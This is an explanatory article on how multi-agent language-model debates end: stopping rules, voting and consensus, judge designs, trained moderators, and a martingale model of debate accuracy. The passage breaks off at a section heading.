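# How multi-agent debates end: consensus, persistent disagreement and the judge's final answer

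## What is multi-agent debate, and why does it need rules for ending?

In multi-agent debate, two or more language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT) answer the same question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers over several rounds. Researchers have worked on it since 2023, mostly to get more accurate answers in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and sometimes to help a person or a weaker model check a stronger model's claims. Each model, or copy of a model, is called an agent, and an agent that argues for an answer is called a debater. Some systems add a judge, a model or person who reads the debate without taking part and decides when it ends, what the answer is, or both.

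The basic version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers alone. The system then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt, asks for an updated response, and repeats this for as many rounds as the designer chooses. In one example, the agents count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent sets up the algebra wrongly and, partly by guessing, arrives at 225. The other works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. After reading this, the first agent corrects its count of rubies but not emeralds, and changes its answer to 560. It doesn't reach 595 until the third round.

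If the designer had allowed only two rounds, the debate would have ended with one agent answering 560 and the other 595. A vote between two agents cannot break that tie, so the system would have needed another way to choose.

### One debate in symbols

A debate has $N$ debaters and a question $x$. In round $t$, debater $i$ writes a response $z_i^t$, and a simple parser extracts a short answer $a_i^t$ from it, for instance by looking for the number after the words "the answer is". The record, $H^t$, is everything the debaters have written through round $t$. In round 1 the debaters see only $x$, and in each later round $t$ they see $x$ and $H^{t-1}$. (In some systems the debaters speak in a fixed order, so later speakers also see the earlier responses from the same round.) The round limit, $T$, is the maximum number of rounds.

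Two more pieces complete the run:

- The stopping rule looks at $H^t$ after each round and returns "stop" or "continue". The debate ends after round $\tau$, which is the first round where the rule returns "stop", or $T$ if it never does.
- The decision rule $D$ turns the record into one final answer, $\hat{y} = D(H^\tau)$.

Consensus in round $t$ means that all $N$ debaters give the same answer, so $a_1^t = a_2^t = \dots = a_N^t$. Persistent disagreement means that at least two debaters still hold different answers in round $T$.

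Not all papers count rounds the same way. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) uses nearly the same notation but numbers the opening answers as round 0, so $T = 2$ means two revisions there and only one here.

Nothing in this procedure forces the agents to agree. Du and colleagues describe debate as a multi-agent game in which convergence isn't guaranteed, although their own agents nearly always ended on a shared answer. Running the debate until everyone agrees could therefore take forever, and extra rounds stop helping long before that. In a pilot on 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that unanimity and accuracy both levelled off by about round 4. Almost every system surveyed in Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) caps the number of rounds. A cap ensures that the debate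 stops, but it may stop without an answer.

### Stopping and deciding are separate choices

Papers often merge the two rules. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven "decision protocols", each of which sets both when the discussion ends and how the answer is chosen. Under the consensus protocols, the debate stops as soon as enough agents agree (more than half, more than 66%, or all of them, depending on the version), and the agreed answer is final. Under the voting protocols, the agents discuss for three rounds and then vote, with another round if the vote is tied. The consensus debates took 1.42 rounds on average and the voting debates 3.38. So if voting beats consensus on some task, we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the cause is the way of counting answers or the roughly two extra rounds of discussion.

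A decision rule can also fail to produce an answer. One of the voting protocols was approval voting, in which an agent may vote for as many answers as it likes. The agents often voted for all of them, and 59% of those debates produced no agreed solution.

*Mol-Debate* (2026), a system for designing molecules, clearly separates its stopping rule from its decision rule. The debate stops when the debaters' shortlists overlap enough and one candidate remains, or when the rounds run out. The system then picks uniformly at random from whatever candidates are left. *ARLArena* (2026) also describes a debate that picks its answer at random from the final candidates if there is no consensus by the round limit. The random draw matters only when several candidates remain, and then the choice doesn't depend on any of the arguments about which one is better.

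### Whether agreement is the goal

The founding papers of 2023 differed on whether the agents should agree. Du and colleagues wanted the agents to reach a common final answer and called the instruction that opens each new round a "consensus prompt". Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, built a panel of agents to grade text written by other models, and deliberately did not ask the panel to agree. The panel talks for a fixed number of turns (two by default), and then the system takes a majority vote if the task is to pick the better of two texts, or an average if the task is to give a score.

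Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, went further by setting an affirmative debater against a negative one. They did this because they worried that a model reflecting on its own work stops producing new ideas once it is confident in an answer, even a wrong one. They told both debaters that they need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer. A judge can end the debate early or pick an answer when the debate reaches its limit of three rounds.

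A split final round thus means the debate is unfinished in the first of these systems, is an ordinary input to a vote or an average in ChatEval, and is expected in the third. But the approaches differ less than they seem to, because neither instant agreement nor compulsory disagreement worked best. Du and colleagues found that prompts which made their agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, and Liang and colleagues found that telling the debaters to disagree on every point did worse than a more moderate instruction.

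### Debaters with their own answers and debaters with assigned ones

The meaning of a split depends even more on where the debaters' answers came from. In one basic set-up, each debater starts with its own answer and may change it, as in the treasure-chest example. In the other, the experimenter assigns opposing answers, and each debater must defend the one it was given.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, assigned one debater the correct answer to a question about a science-fiction story and the other the most tempting wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the story. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer. Human judges got 88% right, against 60% with no debate. Every debate ended in disagreement because the experimenters had assigned opposing answers, so the disagreement was not evidence for either one,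 and the judge could learn only from the arguments. A debater may also have to argue against the answer it would have given by itself. In the turn-by-turn debates of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), for example, the first model picked a side and the second automatically got the other.

When debaters bring their own answers, by contrast, disagreement at the round limit is informative. It could mean that the question is hard or ambiguous, or that one agent has information it hasn't conveyed to the others.

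Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, call the two set-ups competitive and consensus-seeking, and model each as a game between debaters $A$ and $B$. In the competitive game, $A$'s payoff is the probability that the judge picks $A$'s answer, so conceding a point can only lower it. In the consensus-seeking game, both debaters receive $P(Y_A = Y_B)$, the probability that their answers match, so holding out can only lower their payoff. These payoffs idealise the prompts' instructions, and real agents may not follow them closely. Neither formula depends on which answer is correct, so debate would find the truth only if true answers are easier to defend or to agree on.

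Some systems fall between the two. In Liang and colleagues' system, the negative debater is told to disagree with the affirmative side, but it chooses its own answer and can concede. If the two sides still disagree in the last round, that disagreement partly reflects the evidence and partly the prompt.

The tone of a debate is also a poor guide to whether the agents have changed position, so the definitions above compare the answers $a_i^t$ and ignore the wording around them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on 50 opinion questions and told the agents in each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The agents reported strong agreement with each other in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet in every configuration they finished with the option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. Opinion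 questions have no correct answer to pull the agents together, so positions may move more in mathematics.

### Voting, with and without a debate

The simplest decision rule is majority voting: choose the answer that the most debaters hold,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i^\tau = y],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if debater $i$ holds answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, most papers do not require more than half the votes. The argument for voting is an old one. If three voters each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, and the figure climbs towards 100% as voters join. With an individual chance below 50% it falls instead. An odd number of agents rules out ties between two answers, but three agents with three different answers are still stuck.

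Multiple answers can be combined by a vote, without a debate. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which puts the same question to one model many times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies, and takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The method works only where answers come from a fixed set, because longer answers such as essays almost never match exactly.

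Self-consistency can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but spreads its errors over many answers, so the right answer still gets the most votes. But if one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time and the right one 30%, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Debate could help in such cases, because an argument can in principle persuade agents to abandon a popular wrong answer.

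Self-consistency, a majority vote over several responses from the same model, is the usual baseline for debate because it uses extra computation without any exchange of arguments. Three agents over two rounds write six responses, so a fair comparison gives the vote six samples. Du and colleagues found that debate scored 82% on arithmetic, against 69% for a majority vote without debate. On grade-school mathematics it scored 85% against 81%, a gap about the size of the error margins. Chen and colleagues note that in a growing number of later evaluations, debate does no better than a single agent, and that it falls further behind when the single agent uses self-consistency with a comparable amount of computation.

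### How published systems end

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 141 studies, provides the most complete count of designers' choices. Some studies contain more than one design, so the review covers 151 approaches. It records who has authority over the final answer in all 151, and how that answer is reached in the 97 that formalise a method.

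| What the review records | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides (151 approaches) | The debaters collectively | 52.3% |
| | A judge | 39.1% |
| | Hybrid, usually the debaters first and a judge if they fail to agree | 4.0% |
| | Other | 4.6% |
| By what method (97 approaches) | Majority vote | 46.4% |
| | Consensus | 20.6% |
| | Evaluation of the arguments | 13.4% |
| | Scoring | 10.3% |
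| | Weighted vote | 5.2% |
| | Average | 4.1% |

Of the 151 approaches, 54 have no formalised method for producing the final answer. Judges probably account for a good part of these, since about 59 approaches give a judge the final say but only 13 are classified under evaluation of arguments. A few of the others use scores or a committee vote, but in many papers the judge's method is probably whatever a short prompt produces. About six approaches are hybrid designs, which include explicit provisions for debates that fail to resolve themselves.

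The table also mixes rules for stopping a debate with methods of choosing an answer. It lists consensus with majority vote as a method of choosing, but "talk until everyone agrees" is mainly a stopping rule, and it doesn't specify what happens if the debate reaches its cap first. The review doesn't count stopping rules separately. Tillmann also could not always tell whether two papers meant the same thing by "consensus" and "majority vote".

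These shares describe what researchers published, and a common method is not necessarily a good one. Motger and colleagues attribute the dominance of voting to convention rather than systematic comparison. Their literature search began from a narrow query in one database and followed citations for a single pass, so it will have missed some work. It also ended in July 2025, so it contains none of the debate systems of 2026. At least some of those systems still end debates in a familiar way. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), for example, the agents argue only about the earliest step at which their reasoning conflicts, but they still stop when their answers agree.

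## How does a judge end a debate or extract an answer when the rounds run out?

Much of the later work on judges starts from Liang and colleagues' system, which has an affirmative debater, a negative debater and a judge. Developers still use the design. AgentScope's tutorial for agent developers, *Multi-Agent Debate*, implements it, and *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) contains a lightly edited version of the judge's instructions.

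### A judge with two modes

In discriminative mode, the judge reads the record $H$ once both debaters have spoken in a round, and returns one of two values:

$$J_d(H) = \begin{cases} \text{True} & \text{if the debate has produced a solution} \\ \text{False} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The judge ends the debate by returning "True", which Liang and colleagues call an adaptive break, or starts another round by returning "False". If it still hasn't returned "True" by the round limit, it switches to extractive mode, $J_e(H) = a$, and must extract a final answer $a$ from the whole history $H$.

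```
H = empty record
for round = 1 to 3:
    add the affirmative debater's statement to H
    add the negative debater's statement to H
    if J_d(H) is True:
        return the answer the judge supports   # adaptive break
return J_e(H)                                  # extraction
```

The judge has no answer key, so "True" means only that it thinks one of the debaters has found the answer. How sure it must be depends on a phrase in its prompt. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system as Multi-Persona in *Should we be going MAD?* and printed the prompts for both modes. After an ordinary round, the judge fills in a form with four fields: whether it has a clear preference, which side it supports, its reason, and the answer. In the last round, the form omits the first field, so extraction in this version is the same verdict without the option to wait. The form also has no option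 for "neither", although both debaters may be wrong.

### Three debates, step by step

Liang and colleagues illustrate the loop with a geometry puzzle. Circle A, of radius $r$, rolls without slipping around the outside of circle B, of radius $3r$, until it returns to its starting point. How many times does A revolve? The correct answer is 4, because A's centre travels around a circle of radius $r + 3r = 4r$, a distance of $8\pi r$, and $8\pi r / 2\pi r = 4$. The tempting but wrong answer is 3, which comes from dividing B's circumference, $6\pi r$, by A's, $2\pi r$.

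A single model answers 3, then expresses confidence and answers 3 again when it reviews its work. In the debate, the affirmative side answers 3, while the negative side adds one revolution for the trip around B and answers 4. Both statements go into $H$, and the judge has to decide whether they contain a solution. After further exchanges, it sides with the negative debater because the affirmative one has ignored the trip around B. The debate ends in an adaptive break with the answer 4, so $J_e$ never runs. But the judge accepts the extra revolution even though the negative debater only asserts it and never derives it.

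The judge can also postpone its decision. In one debate, the task is to translate a Chinese sentence that literally says someone ate up an enemy division. The affirmative debater keeps "eat up" and the negative debater proposes "eliminate", which is correct. After the first round, the judge finds both arguments valid and declares no preference, so $J_d$ is "False". After the second, it chooses "eliminate". The negative debater had already pointed out the verb's military meaning in round 1 and mostly repeated itself in round 2, so it isn't obvious why the judge's decision changed.

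In a third debate, the correct answer appears only after an extra round. Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down it at 3 m/s, and the debaters have to find her average speed. The affirmative debater averages the two numbers and gets 2 m/s. The negative debater objects that the problem can't be solved without the distance, and offers no number. In its next turn, it calls the distance $d$, adds up the times to get $d + d/3 = 4d/3$, and divides $2d$ by that to get the correct 1.5 m/s. If the designer had forced an extraction after round 1, the only speed either debater had proposed would have been the incorrect 2 m/s.

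### What the extraction judge actually reads

According to the equations, $J_e$ works from the whole debate, but the released program may not do this. In a copy of the MAD Team (2023) code that another developer adapted to run on the open model Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, the judge receives both debaters' latest statements in each round and keeps its own earlier exchanges in memory, so by the last round it has seen the whole debate. But if it still hasn't named an answer by then, the program replaces it with a new judge that has no memory of the debate.

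The program gives this fresh judge one message from each debater, the debater's opening answer. This message is the third item in the debater's memory, after its standing instructions and first prompt. The judge first lists the candidate answers, then selects one.

The fresh judge sees nothing said after the opening statements. In the hill problem, it would read "2 m/s" from one side and an objection with no number from the other, and the correct 1.5 would appear nowhere in its input. It could still solve the problem itself, but then the debate would have contributed very little. The other developer changed parts of this copy, so the published experiments may have run differently. The paper's averages probably wouldn't show the difference, since extraction is the fallback and most debates ended long before it.

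How much the lost rounds matter depends on what the debaters do in them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a critic commenting on a proposed solution and a weaker model judging whether it is correct. On code, logic and mathematics, the judge did just as well without rebuttals, seeing only the solution and the critic's opening speech. But the critic has a complete solution to attack from the start, whereas debaters who are still working out their own answers, as in the hill problem, may not make their most important points until later.

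### Does the adaptive break help?

Liang and colleagues ran most of their tests on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model from the same period. All are far weaker than current models. On 200 arithmetic questions designed to mislead, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26% to 37%. Self-consistency reached 29.5%, and GPT-4 without debate reached 51%. The debates generated about 2.5 times as much text as a single step-by-step answer. That is low for three participants and up to three rounds, which suggests that many debates were short.

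Liang and colleagues counted rounds on the translation task and found that the judge ended most debates after the first. Longer debates concerned harder sentences, with difficulty judged by the lower marks that human translators gave the results. This measure is slightly circular, because poor marks after a long debate could come from the sentence or from the debate. It has some support, however, because debate improved on the model's unaided translations whether it took one, two or three rounds.

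The main evidence for the adaptive break, which lets the judge choose when to stop, is an experiment without it. The researchers fixed the number of rounds in advance, made the judge extract an answer after the last one, and repeated this for each length. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. One round scored best among the fixed lengths, but still scored below the adaptive break.

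Liang and colleagues conclude that most sentences have a good translation after one round and that further debate does harm. The scores fit this conclusion, but the experiment doesn't isolate the causes. Most adaptive debates also stopped after one round, so the gap between the adaptive and one-round systems must come mainly from the minority of debates that continued, or from the different prompts for $J_d$ and $J_e$. Scores may have declined with more rounds because the debaters argued themselves out of good translations, or because the judge judged less well when the record was longer.

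A separate test makes the second cause plausible. The COMET score fell from 84.4 with two debaters to 83.1 with three and 82.9 with four. The researchers read about a tenth of these debates and found that the debaters failed to retain one another's views and the judge had more trouble extracting information. Models have become much better at handling long texts since 2023, so this part of the problem has probably shrunk.

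Whether one round is best also depends on the task. A translator usually has an acceptable version on the first attempt, but the negative debater in the hill problem didn't reach the right speed until its second turn. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* prompts its judge not to decide until it is certain, and preferably to wait for at least two exchanges. The judge can also ask the debaters for more detail.

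Smit and colleagues varied the round limit, again with GPT-3.5. Running the debates on 448 graduate-level science questions cost $4.83 with a limit of two rounds, $5.23 with three and $5.26 with four. The cost would have risen far more if debates had regularly used every round, so here too the judge seems to have stopped most of them early. The limit made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 29%, 28% and 27%. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the model showed little skill for extra rounds to affect.

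Their more damaging result is that Multi-Persona's final answers, averaged over all their datasets, were less accurate than the first debater's opening answer. Stopping early can't fix that, because the negative debater has already spoken by the end of round 1.

### How strongly the debaters should disagree

Smit and colleagues blame the negative debater, whose instructions are to disagree even when the first answer is right. Liang and colleagues had tested the strength of this instruction on 200 sentences that contain an ambiguous word. They wrote four versions:

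- Both sides must reach full consensus on every point.
- Most of the debate should consist of disagreement, with a little consensus on minor points.
- The sides need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer (the default).
- Both sides must disagree on every point.

The debaters followed the last version of the instruction closely, with a disagreement score of 0.988, where 1 would mean that they opposed each other every time. But neither this version nor asking for consensus produced the best translations. Liang and colleagues suggest that debaters who never find common ground start trying to win, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

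Smit and colleagues instead used the prompt to tell the negative debater what percentage of the time to agree with the other agent. On a set of 376 medical exam questions, raising the percentage improved Multi-Persona by about 15%. At 90%, Multi-Persona went from worst to best among the systems they compared on a larger medical set, ahead of self-consistency. The setting carried over to GPT-4 but not very well to Mixtral, an open model. On a 50-question version of Liang and colleagues' trap questions, however, more disagreement was better.

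A small calculation helps to explain the reversal. If a question has two possible answers and the negative debater always takes the one the affirmative debater rejected, exactly one debater is right, and the system is right exactly as often as the judge. If the first debater is right with probability $p$ and the judge picks the right side with probability $q$, the debate improves on the first answer only when $q > p$. On trap questions where $p$ is 0.26, even a judge who tossed a coin would improve on the first answer. On exam questions where $p$ is 0.6, the judge has to be right more than 60% of the time to do so. Compulsory disagreement discards the first answer's accuracy, and the judge has to recover it from the arguments.

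Real debates are less extreme, since most questions have more than two possible answers and the negative debater can concede. Still, a designer who tells the debaters to disagree needs a better judge than one who lets them agree. (Liang and colleagues also found that a judge tends to favour debaters built on its own model, which makes this harder to arrange.)

### Judges that do less or read less

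Some designers take the choice of answer away from the judge. *Learning to Break* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes MADKE, a system in which the debaters can draw on passages from Wikipedia and Google. After each round, the judge reads the debaters' responses and reports whether they agree. If they do, the debate stops immediately, to prevent further rounds from turning correct answers into wrong ones. A separate agent, the summariser, then forms the final answer from the last round's responses.

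Under its prompt, the judge should reply "Yes" if all the answers are "correct and consistent" and "No" if they are inconsistent, but the prompt doesn't cover answers that are consistent and wrong. A judge that follows the system's description and checks only for agreement will end the debate even when the agents agree on a wrong answer.

If the debaters still disagree at the round limit, the summariser has to produce one answer from conflicting statements, yet its instructions forbid it to form an opinion of its own. It can report the majority when two debaters agree against one, but the design gives it no basis for choosing among three different answers. Neither the judge nor the summariser receives the passages that the debaters consulted, so neither can check which debater's claim matches its source. They also don't see earlier rounds, so they can't recover a correct answer that every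 debater has abandoned by the last round.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), by contrast, uses a rule to end the debate and a judge only to score it. A critic argues that another model's response is unsafe, and a defender offers a milder reading. The debate ends when the two agree on a risk band, start repeating themselves or reach the round limit. The judge then reads the full exchange and gives a risk score out of ten. It can choose a score between the two sides' positions, which Liang and colleagues' judge can't do when the debaters offer 3 and 4 revolutions. But the safety judge can't ask for another round if the debate stopped too soon.

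A panel can replace the single judge. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADISSE, a system that checks whether a summary is faithful to its source document. The system assigns half of the debaters the initial position that the summary is faithful and the other half the position that it isn't, but debaters can change their minds. If they all agree after a round, the debate ends with their shared verdict. If they still disagree when the rounds run out, several adjudicators each read the debaters' final arguments and give a verdict with an explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the final answer.

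Each adjudicator reads the same arguments in a different random order, because a model's verdict can depend on which argument comes first. If this sways half the panel one way and half the other, the vote should cancel the effect out. Voting won't correct a mistake that all the adjudicators make, such as overlooking the same invented detail. The adjudicators also read only the last round's arguments, so they may miss an error that a debater found in round 1 but didn't mention again after giving way to the others.

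Koupaee and colleagues name both of these problems, adjudicators who choose wrongly and wrong answers that spread among the debaters, as the main risks of the design. To address them, they run several debates at once, with no contact between them, so that an error in one can't spread to the others. They offer two ways to combine the results. One counts each debate's final answer, including any the adjudicators decided, and the other counts only the agents' votes. These can conflict. For example, three debates with four agents each might judge whether a summary is faithful. In one, all four agents call it unfaithful. In each of the other two, the agents split two against two and the adjudicators decide that it is faithful. A vote by debate gives "faithful", two to one, but a vote by agent gives "unfaithful", eight to four.

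Other designs shorten what the judge reads. According to Motger and colleagues, judges typically have access to the full conversation, but a few receive only a summary written by another agent, as in ERD, a 2024 system for classifying distorted patterns of thinking in mental health care. They report that, across debate systems in general, summaries can cut the cost substantially while results stay competitive, but can lose a critical detail. This risk is serious for a judge because the reason one answer is right may be a single step, such as the extra revolution in the circle problem. If the summariser misses that step's importance and leaves it out, the judge can't tell that anything is missing.

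In Chen and colleagues' debates over whether a model's response contains an error, each debater writes some private reasoning and then an argument, and the judge sees only the argument. The judge may therefore never see a debater's doubts about its assigned side. However, the system can mark a debater's quotations as verified, which may help the judge because a verified quotation is stronger evidence than the debater's own claim.

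### Training a judge when to stop

All of these judges are ordinary models with a prompt. None was trained to judge whether a debate has produced a solution, as $J_d$ requires. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to do this. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the debaters' current responses, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives an answer.

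For training, they recorded debates on 1,000 questions with known answers, half from grade-school mathematics and half from a general-knowledge test. The moderator earned one point for a correctly formatted reply, one for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer or continuing when none did, and, if it stopped, one for answering correctly. The second reward makes "the debate has produced a solution" measurable, because the training program can check the debaters' answers against the key. After training, the moderator has to decide whether to stop without an answer key.

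Hu and colleagues then tested the two skills separately. In one version, the trained moderator gave the final answer, but every debate lasted three rounds. In two others, the moderator chose when to stop, but the answer came from a majority vote in one and an untrained judge in the other. The table gives the accuracy in per cent with two debaters and a limit of five rounds. Every role used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

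| Version | GSM8K (school maths) | AMC (competition maths) | MATH500 (harder maths) | StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained, answers only | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Trained, stops only, then vote | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Trained, stops only, then untrained judge | 80.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 |
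| Trained, stops and answers | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

The same moderator scored 72% on StrategyQA when it could choose when to answer and 62% when it had to answer after round 3. This comparison supports the adaptive break more strongly than the forced-round experiment of 2023, because the same model gives the answer in both cases. It may slightly exaggerate the benefit, since the moderator had learned to choose when to answer, not to answer after a fixed round. Most of the gains disappeared when a vote or an untrained judge chose the answer, so stopping at the right time was not enough by itself.

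Hu and colleagues also counted the debates in which a debater had given the right answer by the time the debate stopped, and how many of those the moderator still got wrong. On 500 general-knowledge questions, the untrained moderator got 77 of 385 such debates wrong, and the trained one got 15 of 351 wrong. The trained moderator was more accurate overall, at 67.2% against 61.6%, even though fewer of its debates contained the right answer.

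The paper credits the fall from 77 to 15 mainly to better choices at the end, but earlier stopping could also explain some of it. The count includes right answers from any round, while the moderator reads only the current one. If a debater gives the right answer in round 1 and drops it in round 2, a moderator that stops in round 4 is counted as missing an answer it may never have seen. The untrained moderator often used nearly all the available rounds. The trained one stopped much sooner, which gave debaters less time to abandon right answers.

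The gains were also uneven. With Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, the trained moderator beat an untrained judge in the style of Liang and colleagues by 10 points on MATH500 (29.4% against 19.0%). On the other benchmarks it led by at most 3 points, tied on general knowledge and lost by a fraction of a point on competition maths. When a 3-billion-parameter moderator supervised the larger Llama debaters, training helped on school maths, StrategyQA and general knowledge, but the untrained judge did better on both harder maths sets. A moderator that small probably can't follow the harder solutions well enough to tell which is right, even if it ends the debate at the right time.

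## Do debaters converge on the right answer or only on the same one?

Debating agents tend to agree eventually, and a small change to the prompt can alter how quickly they do. Du and colleagues' ordinary prompt told each agent to update its response "based off" the other agents' opinions. Their stubborn prompt told it to use those opinions "as additional advice", which led to longer debates and better answers. Du and colleagues found their agents rather agreeable in general, and suggest that training on human feedback may be the reason.

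An agreeable agent may adopt a wrong answer as readily as a correct one. If all the agents adopt the same wrong answer, the debate ends in wrong consensus. One possible cause is conformity, where an agent switches to an answer because others hold it rather than because of their arguments.

Some debates look like real persuasion. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the faces of a cube carry six positive integers, and each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there. The eight products add up to 1,001, and the agents have to find the sum of the faces. Every corner touches one face from each of the three opposite pairs, so the eight products add up to $(a+b)(c+d)(e+f) = 1001 = 7 \times 11 \times 13$, where each bracket is the sum of one opposite pair. The faces therefore add up to $7 + 11 + 13 = 31$. The three agents opened with 18, 1,001 and 31, and after one exchange they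 all answered 31. There was no majority to follow, so the argument for 31 probably persuaded the other two. In other examples every agent starts out wrong and the group still reaches the right answer, which a vote on the opening answers could not do. But Du and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often debate works this way.

### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

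Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain conditions, debate does not change an agent's expected chance of being right. Their model works like Pólya's urn. Each agent has an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for every agent's answer, including its own.

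Suppose that $\alpha$ of the $A$ balls in each urn stand for the correct answer, so that each agent is right with probability $p = \alpha / A$. If $c$ of the $N$ agents answer correctly, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{\alpha + c}{A + N}.$$

On average $Np$ agents answer correctly, and $\alpha = pA$, so

$$E[p'] = \frac{pA + Np}{A + N} = p.$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. For example, if three agents each have six correct balls and four wrong ones, $p$ is 60%.

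| Correct answers in the opening round | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

The chances in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average 60% because the agents' gain in reliability from a lucky start cancels their loss from an unlucky one.

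They don't quite cancel for a majority vote. If the question has only two possible answers, a vote among the three agents is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.6% after it, because the agents have become more likely to be right together or wrong together. The loss is larger when agents are easier to sway. If each urn starts with the equivalent of a single ball, 0.6 of it correct and 0.4 wrong, one exchange brings the vote down to about 62.6%. So stubbornness helps slightly in this example, as it did for Du and colleagues, but it never lifts the debate above the vote on the opening answers. (If the agents start below 50%, the effect reverses and the exchange helps the vote a little.)

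The proof requires each agent's chance of being right to equal the average among the agents it reads. Identical agents who all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a line or ring, who read only their neighbours, may not. If the agents differ but all read one another, their individual chances can change, but the pooled chance stays the same as long as all agents are equally easy to sway.

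The theorem's most important assumption is its updating rule, under which every answer adds one ball, whether or not it is correct or well reasoned. The agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, so the theorem describes a debate in which agents only conform. Whether it applies to language models depends on how closely they match this behavior.

### Accuracy from round to round

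Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with five agents on seven benchmarks. The table gives the individual agents' average accuracy (%) for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54.0 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Professional medicine | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
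| Formal logic | 49.4 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| HH-RLHF (which reply is better) | 46.1 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 45.6 | 45.6 |

Choi and colleagues call these lines essentially flat. That description fits four of the benchmarks, but accuracy on formal logic fell by nearly nine points, and on both mathematics sets it dropped by about five after round 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on arithmetic rose by more than six points between rounds 1 and 2. A martingale can rise or fall by chance in a single debate, but its average over many questions should stay level, so on some tasks these agents were moving in a definite direction, sometimes away from the right answer.

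The starting values are also puzzling, because a single Qwen agent scores 81.4% on arithmetic elsewhere in the paper, far above the 54.0% in round 1. If round 1 means the answers after the first exchange, that exchange lowered accuracy more than all the later ones combined. If it means the opening answers, the two measurements must differ in some other way, perhaps in how the program extracts answers from the text.

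The method used to extract final answers can change whether debate beats a majority vote. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen on GSM8K twice, once with Du and colleagues' extraction method and once after telling each agent to put its answer in a fixed format. With the older method, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. With the fixed format, the vote beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from agents learning to write answers that a parser could read.

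With Qwen, a vote on five opening answers averaged 76.9% over the seven benchmarks, and the best debate design averaged 73.8%. That design scored far lower than the vote on arithmetic (76% against 99%) and clearly lower on GSM8K, but it matched or slightly beat the vote on at least four of the other five benchmarks. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and one round of debate scored within about a point of each other on all four benchmarks tested.

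### A proof that debate should win

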